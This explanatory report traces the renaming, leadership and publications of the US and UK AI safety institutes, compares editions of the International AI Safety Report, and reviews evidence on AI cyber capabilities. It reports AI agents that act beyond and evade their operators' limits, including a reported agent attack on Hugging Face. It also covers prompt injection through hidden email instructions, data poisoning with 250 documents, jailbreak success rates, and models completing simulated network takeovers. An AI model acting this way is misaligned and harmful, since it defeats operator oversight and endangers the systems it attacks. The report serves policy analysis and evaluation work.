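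CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, so the results may not match what people get from Z.ai's online service. The tests covered mathematics, science, software and hacking. Some were public, and others were CAISI's own and had never been released. To put models on a common scale, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses the pattern of successes and failures to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the lower-scoring model has a 50% chance, the higher-scoring one has a chance of about 91%.

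CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026. Overall it was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking it was closer to the American frontier, matching Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from that February. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
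|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on a web browser's engine) | 21.4 | No score | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

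The Chinese models almost match the American ones in science and mathematics, but every model scores above 90% on these tests, so they can no longer distinguish the best models from the others. The gap is much wider in hacking and on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by only six points on a well-known public test of software engineering, but models may have seen public tests during training, so PortBench is probably a better guide to the real difference.

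CAISI also tested how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack but weren't described as malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so these results understate how far people could misuse it.

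Some findings favoured the Chinese model. An attacker can try to hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email that the agent will read. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none worked. GLM-5.2 also resisted attacks that CAISI's software adapted to each model for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the American models. CAISI's remit includes ensuring American "dominance" of international standards, so it is somewhat reassuring that it published these results. It would probably have left them out if it had only wanted to discredit a competitor.

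The centre's attention to China has practical as well as political reasons. It can download an open-weight Chinese model, test it and publish the results without permission. To test an unreleased American model, it depends on a voluntary agreement with the company, which may object to publication.

### Fewer results on American models

Several people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the administration had directed the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. Hsiao (2026) relayed the story on 10 June 2026 in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News that November, which describes the centre as having "stopped publishing its research".

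That description is too broad, because the centre kept publishing. NIST released the assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, five weeks after the reported order, and it included scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. The centre published guidance for AI developers in October and again in late November. The halt seems to apply specifically to reports about American models, but it is unclear what stopped, because NIST's list of the centre's publications doesn't seem to contain a report devoted to an American model since the two joint tests of 2024. Officials may have blocked reports that the centre was still preparing.

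Security could be a reason for the halt, but the UK institute published results on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in 2026, so an American ban was not the only responsible choice. The policy also leaves Americans with a 21-page government report on the weaknesses of a Chinese model but nothing comparable on the models that most of them use.

### The government holds back American models

In 2026 the most consequential decisions about American models came from the commerce secretary and the White House. The administration took some time to settle on a policy. In May, Digitimes reported that the White House planned a voluntary review of the most capable models. A day later it reported that Trump had called off an order on AI safety because the order might inhibit growth.

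Trump nevertheless signed an order within weeks. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by criticizing "overly burdensome regulation" and crediting the administration with freeing the industry from it. The next paragraph warns that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations" that agencies must deal with together.

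The government then intervened in the release of two companies' models. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, it restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to US citizens in mid-June, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. The government was concerned about what the models could do in cyberattacks. Less than two weeks later, Lutnick let companies and government agencies use Mythos, having "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). At about the same time, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages at the government's request.

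These interventions are the best American evidence that priorities followed capabilities. An administration that had campaigned against AI regulation delayed products from two of the country's leading AI companies, at some cost to them, because of what the models could do. Ideology alone would be a strange reason to do that. It is less clear how much the centre's tests influenced the decisions. A limit by citizenship looks like an export control, which is another of the Commerce Department's responsibilities, and the centre's remit covers only unclassified evaluations.

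Trump's order relies on classified tests and government-selected "trusted partners". A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* argues that nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch errors in those tests, and that there are no set criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It recommends that NIST publish criteria in consultation with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors.

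After the White House kept its August evaluation framework unpublished, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House. Keeping test questions secret is easy to defend, but it is harder to see why the public can't know which risks the government tests for or what result would lead it to delay a model.

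### Two directors in four months

The centre's leadership was unstable throughout this period. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) cites a report in The Hill that Collin Burns became director in April 2026 and that the White House pushed him out four days later because of his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration had clashed. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed the resignation without giving a reason, and The Hill reported that the job had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who remained director of NIST, then took over as the centre's acting director.

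Burns's removal is good evidence that politics decided who could lead the centre. It doesn't show that anyone changed the centre's findings, and he was not there long enough to produce any. But it gave his successors reason to be careful about appearing close to a company whose models they were supposed to test, or publishing something the White House would dislike.

The White House also set up a clearinghouse in the centre's field, called Gold Eagle, to find and fix cyber vulnerabilities, but did not name the centre among the agencies developing it, as PYMNTS notes. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, had left in March without a replacement, so the centre had few obvious allies in the administration by the time Fall resigned.

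### "Super intelligence"

The centre's third name came from Trump's objection to the word "artificial", not from anything the centre did. He had complained about the word since launching the AI Action Plan in July 2025, saying the technology was "pure genius". According to Hendrix, he suggested "supreme intelligence" that December, polled his social media followers on several alternatives on 19 September 2026, and told the UN General Assembly three days later that American documents would use "super intelligence". On 29 September he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use "SI" instead of "AI" as far as the law allows, and to stop acknowledging the old term.

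NIST had retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence* by the next day, according to NIST's record of the page. The centre changed its name within two weeks of the order. The new name puts "innovation" before "standards", which the second name had put first.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the remit Lutnick listed in June 2025, with "SI" substituted for "AI" and a few small changes, such as replacing references to one NIST laboratory with "NIST staff". It gives the same three examples of demonstrable risks. The name changed for political reasons, but the substance of the remit did not change.

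The new vocabulary could cause confusion, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, and the centre must now use a very similar term for any AI system, including an ordinary chatbot. The change is also incomplete, since an article on CAISSI's research blog is still called "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations".

### Work under the third name

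Since the renaming, the centre has published on a subject that its remit doesn't mention. On 16 October, it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that get round the limits their operator has set. The definition would cover an agent that makes unauthorised payments, even if it breaks into no computer, but not one that follows a hacker's hidden instructions, because somebody told it what to do.

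NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit security flaws, and to watch for ways a model could copy itself. They also want companies to investigate near-misses and notify the government of incidents. This advice is recognisably about loss of control, although the agencies avoid that term and treat the problem as part of cybersecurity.

The work grew partly out of the AI Action Plan's call for better incident response, and Raunak and Cihon were presenting on it in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the plan covered systems that fail and disrupt services, so the new focus on agents that evade their operators probably came more from that summer's incidents. If so, the centre changed its work in this case because of new evidence, while its remit remained the same.

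On 28 October the AI company Scale released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the centre. Its 600 questions cover areas such as designing and making molecules, where the same knowledge could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, which got roughly half the questions right on average, and the best got about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

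Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, was most surprised that models usually answered a question even after recognising that it could have a harmful use. She had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Sehwag also wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get from a model, which a test score doesn't measure directly. A model might answer two-thirds of the questions correctly and still not help a beginner who lacks equipment or can't tell which answers are wrong. CAISSI took up the problem of measuring uplift a month later in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft open for comment until February 2027.

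Scale and the government announced their partnership in February 2025, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute. The partnership continued through both name changes, the loss of two directors and the reported halt to publications. Max Fenkell, who leads Scale's policy work, told FedScoop that Scale had asked the government which area of national security to start with, and that the government chose chemistry.

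### Closer to the White House

Reuters reported on 12 October 2026 that officials from the centre were to move to the White House. A month later the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. According to ABC News, two anonymous former government officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics of the arrangement fear that officials will alter or suppress the centre's findings, including those on cybersecurity and bioweapons, to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy in such institutions. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre has only $10 million a year, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give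 it more funding and support.

Burns lost his job and the centre reportedly stopped publishing reports before the new arrangement began. This supports the critics, because it suggests the centre's independence was weak even when it reported only to the Commerce Department, but it also means the arrangement may change less than they fear. The optimists have less evidence so far, since there is no sign of a larger budget. In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, without explaining how the government would check their compliance. Giving the centre a bigger role would be one obvious way. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

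The UK institute also moved closer to the head of government when it joined the Cabinet Office in July 2026, and it still publishes results on named American models. A testing body can evidently be near the centre of power and still publish. Publication depends more on whether the people in charge want the results known, and a law could make it depend less on who those people are.

### The bill to put the centre into law

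On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the current budget. The bill would also rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

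Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million and remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right figures. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to work on the amount later. Authorising money does not provide it, because Congress decides spending separately each year.

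At the same meeting, the committee approved a bill directing NIST to improve how it measures the energy and water that data centres use, one of the subjects that has no government evaluator. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had wanted NIST to study the effects on nearby communities as well. She told the committee that the Republican majority had threatened to withdraw the bill if she proposed this study, according to Roll Call.

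Obernolte's bill would still have to pass both chambers. He was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would give the centre a legal basis, add safety provisions for the most capable models and limit state AI laws. In August another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September on a related bill, the FRONTIER Act. After the attack on Hugging Face, he wanted the bill to include rules on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026.

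## What each edition of the international report added and removed

Neither institute publishes all its work, so outsiders have to guess at some of what changed. The International AI Safety Report is easier to follow because anyone can compare its editions. Bengio and his writers have produced five documents: an interim report in May 2024, full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, and two short Key Updates between the full editions.

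The interim report and the first full edition cover almost the same risks, in 13 sections each. The second edition has eight sections. It drops those on bias, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright, and adds one on human autonomy.

### The interim report

Bengio's team had about six months to write the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). It covered only general-purpose AI, but Bengio made it a priority to discuss the risks of that kind of AI comprehensively. He admitted in a closing note that, because of the short schedule, the report omitted many important issues or covered them only briefly. He wanted the next edition to say more about AI's effects on the environment and about the "AI divide", which stops people around the world from benefiting equally from AI.

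The interim report also has about three pages on methods for making AI systems fairer, and neither full edition has a section on them. Developers can correct the data before training, change how the model learns, or adjust its answers afterwards, and the leading companies combine these methods. The harder problem is that people define fairness differently. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether an offender will reoffend, was biased against African Americans by some measures but not by others. Mathematical results suggest that a system may be unable to satisfy every definition at once, although some researchers think it can come close in practice.

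Advisory panel members who still disagreed with the near-final text could have their objections printed on a page titled "Differing views". Both entries are from Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland. He found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also asked for more on education, democracy and the information people rely on, and called the lack of material on human rights assessments "a significant omission".

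The only objections on record from a panel member included a request for a broader report. Neither full edition lists a page of differing views in its contents. Members may still have disagreed, since they could also record dissent in footnotes or decide that it wasn't worth the trouble.

### The first full edition

Bengio kept his promise about the environment. The interim report covered the environment and market concentration together in about two pages. The January 2025 edition gave the environment its own 11-page section, longer than that of any other risk, including biological weapons and loss of control. The section on the AI divide grew from about one page to four, though its new title limited it to research and development. The section on bias grew from two pages to eight. Nearly everything grew because the whole edition was much longer, and bias's share of the pages on particular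 risks stayed at about 9%.

The first edition was thus the broadest of the series. Bengio's team finished it only two months before the UK government announced that its institute would not focus on bias. The only sign of less interest in bias is the missing section on fairness methods. The edition kept a similar section on privacy methods, so it still covered technical remedies for present harms. The team may have moved the remedies for bias into the longer section on bias.

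Bengio had kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but asked them to submit evidence for the first edition. About 15 companies then reviewed that edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

OpenAI's o3 made the edition out of date before it appeared. In a note at the front, Bengio wrote that the model's results suggested developers could overcome some of the limits of earlier models by giving a model more computing power while it worked on a problem. This makes models more expensive to use, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model, R1, that showed costs could fall. Bengio thought o3 mattered for cyberattacks, biological attacks, jobs, loss of control and energy use, but he had no evidence yet of its effects outside tests, and his team did not change its risk assessments.

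### The Key Updates

In *First Key Update*, published in October, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained that significant changes could now happen within months or even weeks, too quickly for a yearly publication to cover. Between full editions, they would therefore issue shorter papers on the most important developments.

The main example was the "reasoning model", which works through intermediate steps before it answers. In January, such models were new and their implications were uncertain. By October, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, millions of people used them daily and found them unremarkable.

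Bengio and colleagues devoted about half of the first update to capabilities. In a year, the length of software task that the best systems could complete half the time had risen from 18 minutes of human work to over two hours. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had risen from under 5% in early 2024 to about 26%. But the best systems still completed fewer than 40% of tasks in realistic simulations of customer service, and only 30% in a simulated software company.

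The other half covered five subjects:

- biological risk
- cyberattacks and cyber defence
- AI companions, which are chatbots that people form continuing relationships with
- jobs
- the monitoring and control of AI systems

The International AI Safety Report said that some AI companion services claimed tens of millions of users. It said these chatbots might relieve loneliness, but also cited reports of emotional dependence and self-harm. It found that AI had been widely adopted with little effect on overall employment or wages, though one study suggested that young people in the occupations most exposed to AI might be doing worse.

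They chose these subjects because significant new evidence had appeared on each since late 2024. Four months later they used a different test, choosing "emerging risks" partly because so little is known about them. The results were nearly the same, however. All five subjects fit under headings in the second edition, and none of the six that later lost their sections is among the five. Perhaps researchers had learned little that was new about bias or energy use in the meantime. The team may also have already settled on a narrower scope, since the planning phase for the second edition had ended in July.

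*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) turned to safeguards. Its main theme was "defence in depth", the use of several imperfect protections in the hope that one will catch what another misses. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers, and watch for misuse after release. Tests showed why layers were needed. Skilled attackers given ten tries could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time, and adding as few as 250 malicious documents to a model's training data could make it misbehave in response to particular prompts.

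The number of companies with published safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. These frameworks set out the tests and protections a company intends to use as its models become more capable.

The second update's focus on technical safeguards also favoured some risks over others. Bengio and colleagues described these safeguards as having two purposes, to prevent misuse and to prevent or limit malfunctions. Such safeguards don't protect against most systemic risks. For example, a filter on a chatbot's answers cannot stop a few companies from dominating the market or reduce the electricity that a data centre uses.

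No Key Update seems to have followed the second edition. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), a web page revised in June 2026, still describes the November paper as the second of two. If no other update has appeared since, the series has not covered the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Bengio responded to the attack through the UN panel he co-chairs, which made it the subject of its first brief.

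### The second edition

The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), in time for a summit in India later that month. Bengio mentioned its smaller scope in his foreword, and a footnote describes the scope as "narrower than that of the 2025 Report, which also addressed issues such as bias", also listing environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

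The footnote names four of the six topics that lost their sections. It leaves out market concentration and the research divide, perhaps because the edition still covers parts of both elsewhere. Near the front, the edition reports that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in his foreword that the edition also reviews the "concentration of power".

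Bengio and colleagues cited the Bletchley Declaration to justify focusing on emerging risks, but their list looks like a compromise between the frontier risks named there and the old, broad list. They kept a section on jobs and added one on human autonomy, both of which are about AI's broad effects on society. They also kept a section on reliability, even though mistakes are already common in ordinary chatbots.

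The International AI Safety Report also makes some smaller changes. The section on fake content now covers "criminal activity" too. The section on models that anyone can download has moved from the end of the chapter on risks to the chapter on managing risks. That chapter also has a new section on societal resilience, meaning how well a society can resist harm from AI and recover from it. For the years to 2030, the report uses new scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

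At the summit in Delhi, a moderator asked Bengio what had changed between the two editions. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), he pointed to a change in the technology itself, the rapid rise of AI agents that can work by themselves for long periods.

### What the page counts show

The contents pages of the two full editions give a rough measure of the change. Each section's length below is the number of pages from its first page to the first page of the next section.

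| Risk | Category | Pages in January 2025 | Pages in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content (2026: and crime) | Malicious use | 5 | 5 |
| Manipulation | Malicious use | 5 | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | Malicious use | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Malicious use | 9 | 7 |
| Reliability | Malfunctions | 4 | 5 |
| Bias | Malfunctions | 8 | No section |
| Loss of control | Malfunctions | 10 | 8 |
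| Jobs | Systemic risks | 9 | 5 |
| Research and development divide | Systemic risks | 4 | No section |
| Market concentration | Systemic risks | 5 | No section |
| Environment | Systemic risks | 11 | No section |
| Privacy | Systemic risks | 5 | No section |
| Copyright | Systemic risks | 5 | No section |
| Human autonomy | Systemic risks | No section | 7 |
| Total | | 87 | 51 |

Malicious use takes up 26 pages in both editions, but its share of the pages on the three risk categories rose from 30% to 51%. Systemic risks fell from 45%, the largest share, to 24%, the smallest. Malfunctions stayed at about 25%, even though the later edition no longer includes bias among them.

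Malicious use takes up a larger share of the 2026 edition only because that edition cut six sections from the first. If nothing else had changed, malicious use would have had 26 of the remaining 49 pages, or 53%, which is slightly more than it has now. The sections on biological weapons and loss of control became shorter, while manipulation gained two pages. Together, the sections on cyberattacks and biological weapons contain less material than in 2025, but they look more prominent because there is less around them.

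The increase looks smaller when the 26 pages are compared with the whole main text, from the introduction to the conclusion. Coverage of malicious use rose only from 14% to 20% of that text. The second edition is shorter overall, and most of the lost pages came from the chapter on risks, which shrank from 96 pages to 52. The chapter on managing risks went from 57 pages to 50, so the two chapters are now almost the same length.

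These figures are approximate because sections can begin halfway down a page, which could make any figure wrong by a page or so, and because the two editions may fit different amounts of text on a page. An error of a page or two would not change the overall result. Counting the sections on downloadable models as part of the risks in both editions would not change it either, and gives malicious use 27% in 2025 and 46% in 2026.

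A more serious limitation is that a topic can lose its section and still appear under another heading. In the interim report, Bengio treated sexual deepfakes partly as an abuse of privacy. The second edition puts intimate images made without consent under malicious use, so some of the old material on privacy has probably moved there. A biased medical chatbot could also come up under reliability. But a passing mention is less useful than a section, because an official looking for research findings on AI and discrimination has to search the text of the 2026 edition, whereas the 2025 edition had eight pages on the subject.

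Section length is also a poor measure of how dangerous the writers consider a risk. The environment had the longest section in 2025 and none in 2026, but Bengio is unlikely to have considered it the gravest risk and then, a year later, no risk.

### Who decides the scope

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the interim report and the first edition. It gives the chair, Bengio, authority over the scope, the choice of writers and the final wording. The panel of government nominees must meet at least twice for each report, but it only advises, and the chair decides if its members cannot agree.

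The panel still has some influence. In the foreword to the interim report, Bengio thanked its members for helping to shape the scope at the start. In an August 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper on the report's future, Pouget and colleagues nevertheless described its scope as narrow and its set of stakeholders as limited. The report still had 13 risk sections then, so "narrow" has meant different things at different times.

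A 2024 rule required the report to aim to be "comprehensive" about the risks of whatever AI systems were in scope. The chair could limit the kinds of AI covered, as Bengio did when he chose general-purpose AI, but the report was then supposed to cover all the important risks from those systems. The second edition fits badly with this rule because it also covers general-purpose AI but deliberately leaves out some of its known risks.

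The rules formally applied only to the first two publications, so this doesn't mean that Bengio broke them. The UK government had said that somebody should review the rules before any more publications appeared, but it is unclear whether anyone did. The official web page on Bengio's panel and its procedures records only one change by July 2025, a new list of members.

Bengio doesn't say in his foreword whom he consulted about the narrower scope or what they asked for. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who had led the writing and the scientific work on the first edition, advised him during the planning phase from February to July 2025. He probably settled the scope, or at least its outline, in those months. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl then led the writing.

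Eighteen companies and about 30 civil society groups reviewed the draft. The companies included OpenAI, which had not reviewed the first edition, and the civil society groups included the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had objected when the UK institute stopped focusing on bias. Copyright, privacy, market concentration and energy use are awkward subjects for large AI companies, so it would be useful to know what those companies said about the report's scope. But many of them also reviewed the first edition, which covered all four subjects.

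Another possible influence is the secretariat, which works partly inside the UK institute. Its formal duties are mostly administrative: it recruits writers, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow. But it also advises the chair "in all their duties", and on how to make the report suitable for policymakers, so its staff could influence the report's scope, though they don't decide it. The UK government (2025) announced that it would provide the secretariat only until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home, and a year later they had apparently not found one.

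The UK institute's share of the secretariat staff fell from eight of the ten people named in the first edition to nine of the 14 named in the second. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the institute used the secretariat to impose its own narrower focus, because one persuasive official could have more influence than several administrators.

### The missing American nominee

Saif M. Khan of the Commerce Department was the United States' nominee on the panel for both the interim report and the first edition. The United States was still on the panel in July 2025, after Trump took office, when the official list named Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel in the same department. Both Key Updates still refer to 30 countries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) gives the number as 29, and the published list contains every country from the July 2025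 list except the United States. The United States therefore seems to have withdrawn between late November 2025 and early February 2026.

When the edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the US had given feedback on earlier versions but had declined to back the final one. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment. Without an official reason, it is unclear whether the administration objected to something in the text or was avoiding international commitments. In January 2026 it had also taken the US out of the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

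The withdrawal reveals little about the report's content. The panel only advises, so whether a country is listed doesn't show whether it accepts the findings. Americans also remained heavily involved. Researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Berkeley helped write the second edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it.

Washington may still have had some effect. American officials commented on drafts, and the writers may have accepted some of their suggestions, as they did with other reviewers. Two of the dropped topics, bias and the environment, are close to subjects that the Trump administration was removing from its own guidance on AI risk. Bengio could have cut them to keep American support, which the report lost anyway. There is no direct evidence that this was his reason, and Pouget and colleagues had recommended a narrower report before Trump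 was elected. The American comments on the drafts would help to settle the question, but they are not public.

The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, no longer backs the report. This probably weakens the report's authority, because its purpose is to give governments a shared account of the evidence. China, by contrast, has had a nominee on the panel for every edition.

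## Whether evidence on cyberattacks and biological weapons supports the new priorities

Cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons have remained priorities through every change of name and scope. Both institutes put them first, and the second edition of the international report still has a section on each. The evidence about them has grown a great deal since 2025, but ministers chose their priorities before the newer results existed, so those results can show at most that the ministers guessed well.

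The two full editions of the International AI Safety Report help separate the evidence available before the UK and US institutes were renamed from the evidence that came later. Bengio's team finished the first edition on 5 December 2024, ten weeks before Kyle renamed the UK institute and six months before Lutnick renamed the US centre. The second edition draws on research published before December 2025. Ministers also had access to unpublished tests and classified assessments, so the first edition may understate what they knew.

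### Cyberattacks: a steep trend from a low base

In the first edition, Bengio called the risks from AI-assisted cyberattacks "growing but currently limited". Models had shown ability in "low- and medium-complexity cybersecurity tasks", and state-sponsored groups were "actively exploring" AI to survey their targets.

Models were improving fastest at finding flaws in software, which is one part of an attacker's job. On a test drawn from the US government's AI Cyber Challenge, OpenAI's o1 found 79% of the flaws in September 2024, compared with 21% for GPT-4o, released four months earlier. But systems that look for flaws this way usually have access to the code, whereas someone breaking into a network knows little about how it works and has to complete every step of the attack. On one set of hacking puzzles, models without guidance couldn't solve any that had taken the best human teams more than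 11 minutes. No published system had broken into a real network by itself, and OpenAI rated o1 as low risk for cyberattacks.

In February 2025, Kyle therefore had good public evidence for the upward trend he described, but little evidence that a serious danger already existed. Lutnick had slightly more evidence by June. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a later publication by the UK institute (AISI), no model had completed an expert-level hacking task in the institute's tests before April 2025. The first success came after Kyle's speech, and perhaps only weeks before Lutnick called cybersecurity a "demonstrable" risk.

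### Attackers take up AI

By its second edition, the International AI Safety Report stated that criminals and state-linked groups were "actively using" general-purpose AI in their operations. In the clearest case, an AI developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models for 80–90% of the work of a break-in, with people stepping in only for critical decisions.

It was harder to tell how much AI had added to cybercrime as a whole. By one count, ransomware and other destructive attacks had risen by 87%, but Bengio's team thought other causes probably contributed more than AI. Most of the evidence comes from incident reports, which rarely show whether an attack would have failed without AI.

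The edition's best-known figure comes from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, where one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. The executive summary describes these as the flaws "present in real software", which is a bigger claim, because nobody knows how many flaws real software contains. The first edition reported 79% for o1, but on a different test, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether AI got better or worse.

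However, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". The systems ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done, and failed to recover from simple errors. One system placed in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high school students but solved nothing in a professional one. Nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish.

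### The cyber range tests

That judgement appeared in February 2026 and was out of date within the year. AISI tests how well AI models carry out long attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In November 2025 its researchers estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February they had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed better than even the faster estimate predicted.

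One cyber range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from a first look at the network to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It did not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates attacks on systems that control physical equipment.

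Three successes in ten attempts is not reliable performance, so the April result weakened the February judgement but did not quite refute it. The network was also an easy target because it had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

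The results improved quickly over the following months:

| Results published | Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | Not solved |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
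| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Failed every attempt |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Solved in all 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Solved in all 12 runs |

The May figures come from an AISI post quoted by Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Zero Energy had stronger controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no planted route for attackers to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), so the models had to discover weaknesses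 its builders did not know about.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that made the models' task easier: their cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and an error in the setup gave the attacker extra access.

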